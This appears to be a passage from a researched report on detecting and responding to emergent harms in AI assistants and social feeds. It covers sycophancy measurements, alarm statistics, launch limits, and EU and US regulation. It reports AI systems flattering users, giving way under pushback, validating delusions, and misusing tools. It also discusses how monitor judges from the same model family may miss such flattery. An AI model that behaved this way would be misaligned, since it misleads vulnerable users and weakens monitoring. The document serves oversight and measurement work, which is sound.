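Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) directly examines the assistant's behaviour. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In about 6 per cent of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic judge checked for sycophancy by assessing whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure and gave praise in proportion to merit.

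It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12 per cent of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 3 per cent, out of 9). Anthropic therefore focused on relationships, although the rate for spirituality was higher.

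When users pushed back, Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations, compared with 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic thinks pressure makes Claude give way. That is likely, but longer conversations also give users more chances to object and Claude more chances to flatter. Replaying the same conversations with and without the objection would separate the two explanations.

### Setting an alarm

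Once the company has used a search to identify a behaviour and measure its normal rate, it can track that behaviour daily. Suppose it samples 200,000 conversations a day, and the usual rate of severe reality distortion is 1 in 1,300. That gives 154 cases on an average day. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is about the square root of the average, or 12.4. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at 191 cases, 24 per cent above normal.

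If the true rate rises by 24 per cent, the count will reach the alarm threshold of 191 on about half of all days, so the alarm will probably go off within a day or two. A rise of 32 per cent would trigger it on the first day about 80 per cent of the time. Chance alone should set it off only once every year or two. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a week's conversations are counted together, the average is 1,077 and the alarm can go off at a rise of 9 per cent.

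All this assumes a perfect judge. A judge that misses some cases and flags some harmless conversations makes the alarm much less sensitive:

| Judge | Flags on a normal day | Alarm | Rise needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 154 | 191 | 24% |
| Finds 80% of cases, with 1 false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations | 323 | 377 | 44% |
| Finds 80% of cases, with 1 false alarm per 100 | 2,122 | 2,260 | 114% |

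The judge in the last row correctly classifies 99 per cent of harmless conversations, but the problem would still have to more than double before the alarm was likely to go off.

A change in the judge's errors is worse still. Suppose a new version of the assistant writes more warmly, and the judge in the middle row starts to mistake some of this warmth for validation. If its false alarms rise from 1 to 1.3 per 1,000, it flags 60 more conversations and sets off the alarm, although the true rate hasn't changed. To check whether the increase is real, people can read about a hundred of the flagged conversations. On a normal day, 38 per cent of the flags are correct. That share would fall to 32 per cent if the 60 extra flags were false alarms, but rise to 48 per cent if they came from a real increase.

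Real counts also vary more than the square-root rule predicts, because people use assistants differently at weekends and one person may have many similar conversations in a day. A threshold based on several weeks of actual counts is safer.

The same calculation can reveal growth in a cluster nobody has been watching, but testing many clusters produces false alarms. With 3,000 clusters and a threshold of three standard deviations, about four would exceed the threshold every day by chance. The team can check each of these again in the next day's sample and investigate only those that are still high.

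### What the transcripts leave out

Conversations show only a small part of a user's life. Someone who quits a job on an assistant's advice may never mention it again. Anthropic acknowledges that its guidance study couldn't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise. Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation in isolation, so they could have missed someone who gradually stopped consulting friends over six months and a hundred conversations that each looked harmless.

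The judges come from the same model families as the models they judge. Claude models rated Claude's conversations, and OpenAI's models rated ChatGPT's. If training has led a family of models to treat warm agreement as kind, the judge may pass the replies it should flag. Checking only flagged conversations won't reveal this, so people also have to read some that the judge passed. A judge from another company would miss different problems, but sending it users' conversations creates a new privacy problem.

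The sample also has gaps. OpenAI's search covered only users whose settings allow it to use their conversations to improve its models, and Anthropic's studies covered consumer accounts but not business ones. People who opt out may be more cautious than average or have more sensitive things to discuss, so the bias could be in either direction, and a company can't measure it by reading the conversations that remain.

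The company also decides which questions to ask and which answers to publish. Anthropic's pilot for outside researchers reduces this control somewhat, but the researchers still depend on the company for access.

### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can replay public conversations, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million chats from people who used ChatGPT for free between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these chats. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in these replies with the rates in OpenAI's real traffic.

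For the three newest models, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. GPT-5.1's habit of using its web search as a calculator also appeared in tests on these conversations, at a rate similar to the real one. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 when the judge could not see the models' private reasoning, which an outsider would not have.

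The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, so they are unlikely to reveal the escalation that Sharma and colleagues found over dozens of exchanges. Only OpenAI could have discovered how large the errors were, and an outsider studying another company's model cannot make the same check.

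Public chats can still help outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, then used GPT-5.4 to check the replies for any kind of misalignment. They admit that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may be "marking its own homework" when it rates other OpenAI models. The ranking barely changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also from OpenAI. An independent group could repeat the comparison with judges from several companies.

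Donated conversations can show one person's history over months, possibly with several assistants, and researchers can ask donors what happened next. Public collections and company samples offer neither. If 500 volunteers each donated 400 conversations, researchers would have 200,000, as many as in the daily sample above. But if severe problems affect one user in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 volunteers would have one. Researchers could find more cases by recruiting people who already worry about their use of an assistant, but they couldn't estimate prevalence from this group.

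Other evidence is already public. Sharma and colleagues cite a study that identified six classes of harmful behaviour in conversation excerpts that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. They also cite an analysis of the top posts in a forum for people with AI partners, some of whom had first used the assistant for practical tasks. People post what they find striking, so researchers can use these posts to decide which problems to look for but not to estimate how common they are.

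Clinical case reports have the same weakness, but they can describe what happened to a person after the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues mention reports that link long conversations with chatbots to delusions and real-world harm. A report can't establish that the chatbot caused the illness, since someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more. But a company can search its own conversations for the specific pattern a report describes and find out how many other users have had a similar exchange.

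## Deciding what to do with a finding

Once an alarm has gone off and a quick check suggests that the rise is real, a company has to choose a response, often before anyone knows the cause. The options differ in how fast they work and in what they fail to fix. The times below are rough:

| Response | Time to take effect | Side effects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for more data | None | More people meet the behaviour | Everything |
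| Slow or freeze the rollout | Minutes to hours | Delays the new version's benefits | The behaviour, for users who already have it |
| Patch an assistant's prompt | Hours | Can change unrelated answers | The trained tendency and the reward behind it |
| Reweight a signal | Hours or days for a feed, a new training run for an assistant | Other content rises, and usage may fall | Old logs, users' habits and the launch criterion |
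| Roll back | About a day | Loses the new version's improvements | Any faults in the old version |
| Retrain | Weeks or months | May introduce new faults | Flawed examples, if they stay in the training data |

Companies can combine a prompt patch with a rollback. Two days after it finished rolling out the GPT-4o update, OpenAI patched the prompt, then spread the full rollback over about a day to keep the service stable. A patch is useful while a company prepares a fuller fix, but it covers only the products that use that prompt, and the tendency can return when someone rewrites the prompt. Rolling back a feed's ranker doesn't undo all of its effects, since users still follow the accounts they followed because of it.

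A company should require stronger evidence for responses that are harder to undo. If it suspects a problem with 30 per cent confidence, freezing a rollout for a day does little harm even if the suspicion is wrong. Retraining the model based on a wrong diagnosis wastes weeks and leaves the real cause in place.

### What waiting costs

Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a day, and the rate of severe reality distortion seems to have risen from 1 in 1,300 conversations to 1 in 1,000. If the rise is real, each day of waiting means about 23,000 more such conversations. It is reasonable to wait an afternoon while staff read a hundred flagged conversations. Waiting two more weeks for data is worthwhile only if some plausible result would change the decision.

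TikTok withheld a safeguard from about 10 per cent of US users, roughly 15 million people, to collect data. The safeguard broke up runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness and extreme dieting. Carville (2026), in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*, quotes a confidential company document that describes the decision as "a delicate balance" between safety and being able to measure the effect on the number of daily users.

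The control group included minors. One was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old whom TikTok assigned to it in January 2022 and who died by suicide the next month. According to a letter to TikTok that Senator Blackburn's office (2026) published, the company later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks and found themes such as sadness or personal struggles in 73 per cent of them. Nearly 10 per cent broke TikTok's own rules. One case can't show what the safeguard would have changed. The two senators who signed the letter asked for the experiment's full results. A TikTok spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users".

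A much smaller group would have answered the business question. If half of all users open the app on a given day, a company can detect a change in that share of about 0.04 percentage points with a control group of 15 million, and about 0.11 points with 1.5 million. TikTok's review recommended shrinking the group to below 1 per cent of users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. But a smaller group doesn't justify including children, or continuing the test after the company has good reason to think the safeguard works.

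### Setting limits before the launch

Pre-registration can stop a good engagement result from settling the matter, if the plan includes a limit on the harm. Suppose an assistant is sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people ask for personal advice, and the company decides that it will not accept more than 10 per cent. It judges 5,000 such conversations with the new version, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.8 points either way:

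| Measured rate | Confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | 8.2 to 9.8% | Launch |
| 9.5% | 8.7 to 10.3% | Hold the rollout and judge more conversations |
| 11.0% | 10.1 to 11.9% | Withdraw |

In the middle row, the company can resolve the uncertainty by collecting more data. If the rate is still 9.5 per cent after 20,000 conversations, the interval narrows to 9.1 to 9.9 per cent, and the company can launch. The hold needs a deadline, because otherwise some users will stay indefinitely on a version that nobody has approved.

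The table leaves out engagement because, if the company added engagement and sycophancy into one score, a large enough rise in return visits would outweigh any amount of flattery. The company can use return visits to choose between two versions that both meet the limit, but not to justify a version that fails it.

The limit should stay at 10 per cent from one launch to the next. If the company instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten launches could take the rate from 9 to 19 per cent without breaking the rule. It also helps to name one person outside the product team who can override the limit but must give written reasons for doing so.

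A plan can also include rules for warnings that come without a measurement. For instance, if two expert testers independently raise the same concern, the rollout stops until someone has built a test for it. Such a rule might have delayed the GPT-4o update by a few days.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiments

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad". Facebook trained a model to predict these ratings and used it to rank "bad" posts lower in the feed. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes the results from an internal summary.

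The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the results were good apart from this drop in sessions, and the drop was the team's reason for trying something else. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved that version, which left more objectionable content in the feed but didn't reduce sessions or time spent.

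Demoting more posts can prevent fewer views. In an invented example where each post would get 1,000 views, cutting the views of 100 posts by 80 per cent prevents 80,000 views, while cutting the views of 200 posts by 20 per cent prevents only 40,000. The news report doesn't give the real figures, so the size of the sacrifice is unknown.

Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. There is also a reasonable case for gentle demotion, because the model will sometimes mispredict what users would say, and users may call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world. Strong demotion makes each of these mistakes more harmful.

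That case would be more convincing if the summary had given it as the reason, but the summary cites the fall in sessions, which Osborne's "solely" doesn't rule out. Some employees complained that they often had to show that a fix wouldn't hurt growth or anger powerful partisans. Gizmodo described the result as a lesson in being "bad for the world" in moderation. The critics have the stronger argument on the available evidence, though a company can legitimately weigh a drop in visits. Facebook could have decided beforehand how much it wanted to reduce such posts, then looked for the version that achieved this with the smallest drop in visits. It could also have run the stronger version for longer to see whether visits recovered, as YouTube's watch time did within three months of demoting "trashy" videos.

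After the 2020 election, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers as one of its emergency changes. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

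Roose and colleagues' sources said that policy staff, who worried about the effect on right-wing sites, resisted two other proposals. One would have told users when they had interacted with false news. The other would have demoted pages whose posts provoke large numbers of hateful comments. Rosen denied that politics or usage had stopped either proposal. He said that the notices had worked less well than hoped, and that opponents could have sabotaged a page by filling it with toxic comments. The second objection is a good one, because demoting those pages could have created a new way to game the ranker.

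### OpenAI's release rules

On 2 May 2025, four days after it began withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give expert testers more weight, add sycophancy tests to the release process, and explain even small updates and their known limitations. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which users could volunteer to try the model first.

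The first rule addresses what went wrong in April, but OpenAI did not say how serious a problem has to be or who decides. A tester who feels that a model is "slightly off" may still be overruled. The alpha phase is better for finding problems than for measuring them, because people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably more experienced with it than the users most likely to be harmed.

Little public evidence from 2026 shows how far OpenAI has followed these rules, and it isn't publicly known to have blocked any launch under them. Some indirect evidence is favorable, since OpenAI's replays of past conversations before a release are consistent with its promise of better offline tests. GPT-5.5's goblins reflect less well on the company. They are harmless, so releasing the model didn't break the rule, but OpenAI used an instruction to suppress them, which shows how a prompt patch can be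 used instead of delaying a launch. A published list of postponed launches, with the reason for each, would be much better evidence.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union regulates some of these decisions. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) counts 28 such services. Article 34 requires each of them to assess every year whether its design, including its recommender, creates systemic risks, for example to minors, elections or mental well-being. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take effective measures against the risks, and an independent auditor checks compliance once a year at the company's expense.

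These duties come close to requiring a search for emergent objectives, but companies have a lot of freedom in how they measure. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's risk report for 2025. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing long runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, but it doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates, so an auditor has little to test the models against. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so those removals can't show whether it works. TikTok also measures its user controls by how many people adopted them.

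In November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA for the largest services, preliminarily found TikTok's "For You" feed in breach of the act. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based ranking. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, along with internal documents and data, and chose to focus on videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules.

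They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms preparing for them. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision.

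The European Commission had already objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications in February (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). A final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an estimate of more than €30 billion for TikTok's 2025 turnover, which would put the maximum fine above €1.8 billion. Critics are impatient, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok with no far-reaching consequences so far (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

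In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The fine did not concern X's ranking. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposed remedies, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026).

In July, NL Times' *"Addictive design": Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules* (2026) reported a preliminary finding against Meta on the addictive design of the two platforms. On 3 December, the European Commission added one on scam advertisements in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to the Commission, this risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Scam advertising is a different problem from unintended objectives, but the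 failure is relevant here because a company can identify a risk every year without reducing it. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covers a separate outcome from the same day.

### Chatbots and the AI Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, based on its 159 million monthly users in the EU. This made it the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA's strictest duties, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI doesn't have to meet these duties until January 2027.

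It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT's user figure counts only people who use its web search, while many conversations involve no search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. If the Commission disagrees, OpenAI might have to study how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not whether it flatters someone who asks about leaving a partner.

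Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this level of risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, also calls for monitoring after release. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining these developers.

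These duties are better suited to sudden disasters than to habits that a model develops gradually. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, so a rise in flattery doesn't count unless someone connects it to such harm. The code does list harmful manipulation among the risks to assess, but it describes this as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour, which fits a propaganda campaign more easily than a habit nobody intended.

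In September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a bill that would ban platforms from using only engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

### What researchers can get

Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers collect data that is already public on a large platform, and lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks. In principle, these requests could cover the results of a company's A/B tests, which would show far more about a ranker than an outside audit can.

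In practice, researchers' access to platform data has been mixed. X's fine was partly over access to public data, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. Researchers could only begin requesting internal data that month. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, but there is little evidence yet of how complete the data are or how long requests take.

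The right to public data will probably give researchers very little data on assistants. It covers what is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which doesn't include other people's conversations. Researchers who want to know how often ChatGPT validates delusions will need to use the route for vetted researchers, and will have to convince a regulator that the law covers the chat function.

### What companies had measured, in American courts

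The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's risk assessments, so much of the pressure on platforms comes from lawsuits. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Plaintiffs have therefore argued that a platform's design harmed them, regardless of what users posted, and have cited companies' internal research as evidence that executives knew about the harm.

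In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube and awarded a young woman $6 million. Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The companies argued that their products can't be blamed for complex mental health problems. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied them a new trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

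A Massachusetts case depends more directly on measurement. According to The American Bazaar, the state alleges that Meta's own data showed harm to children, and that executives rejected changes that the company's research showed would improve teenagers' well-being. In April, the state's highest court ruled that Section 230 doesn't bar the claims because the alleged harm comes from how the platform works, according to Mealey's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026). The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the allegations are true.

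In August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let thousands of similar lawsuits proceed. It held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). It did not decide whether the law covers claims about design (The Next Web, *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230*). The campaign group EPIC (2026) considers the ruling important because companies will have to hand over internal documents before they can appeal on this point. The document on TikTok's control group also came out of litigation.

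The distinction between design and content works best for features like endless scrolling. It is harder to apply to a ranker that has learned to promote outrage, because the harm depends partly on what the promoted posts say. A court could accept Judge Kuhl's reasoning about Instagram and still find that Section 230 protects such a ranker.

These cases also give companies a reason not to look for unintended objectives. In memos that The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained, Facebook's data scientists wrote that the 2018 formula had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and one of them later called this "an increasing liability". A lawyer could conclude from such memos that the company should not have done the research. Under the DSA, however, a company can be fined just for failing to assess a risk. An American company with European users therefore has to produce the kind of evidence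 that a plaintiff in the United States might later request. Its safest course is to act on what it finds and keep a record of what it did.
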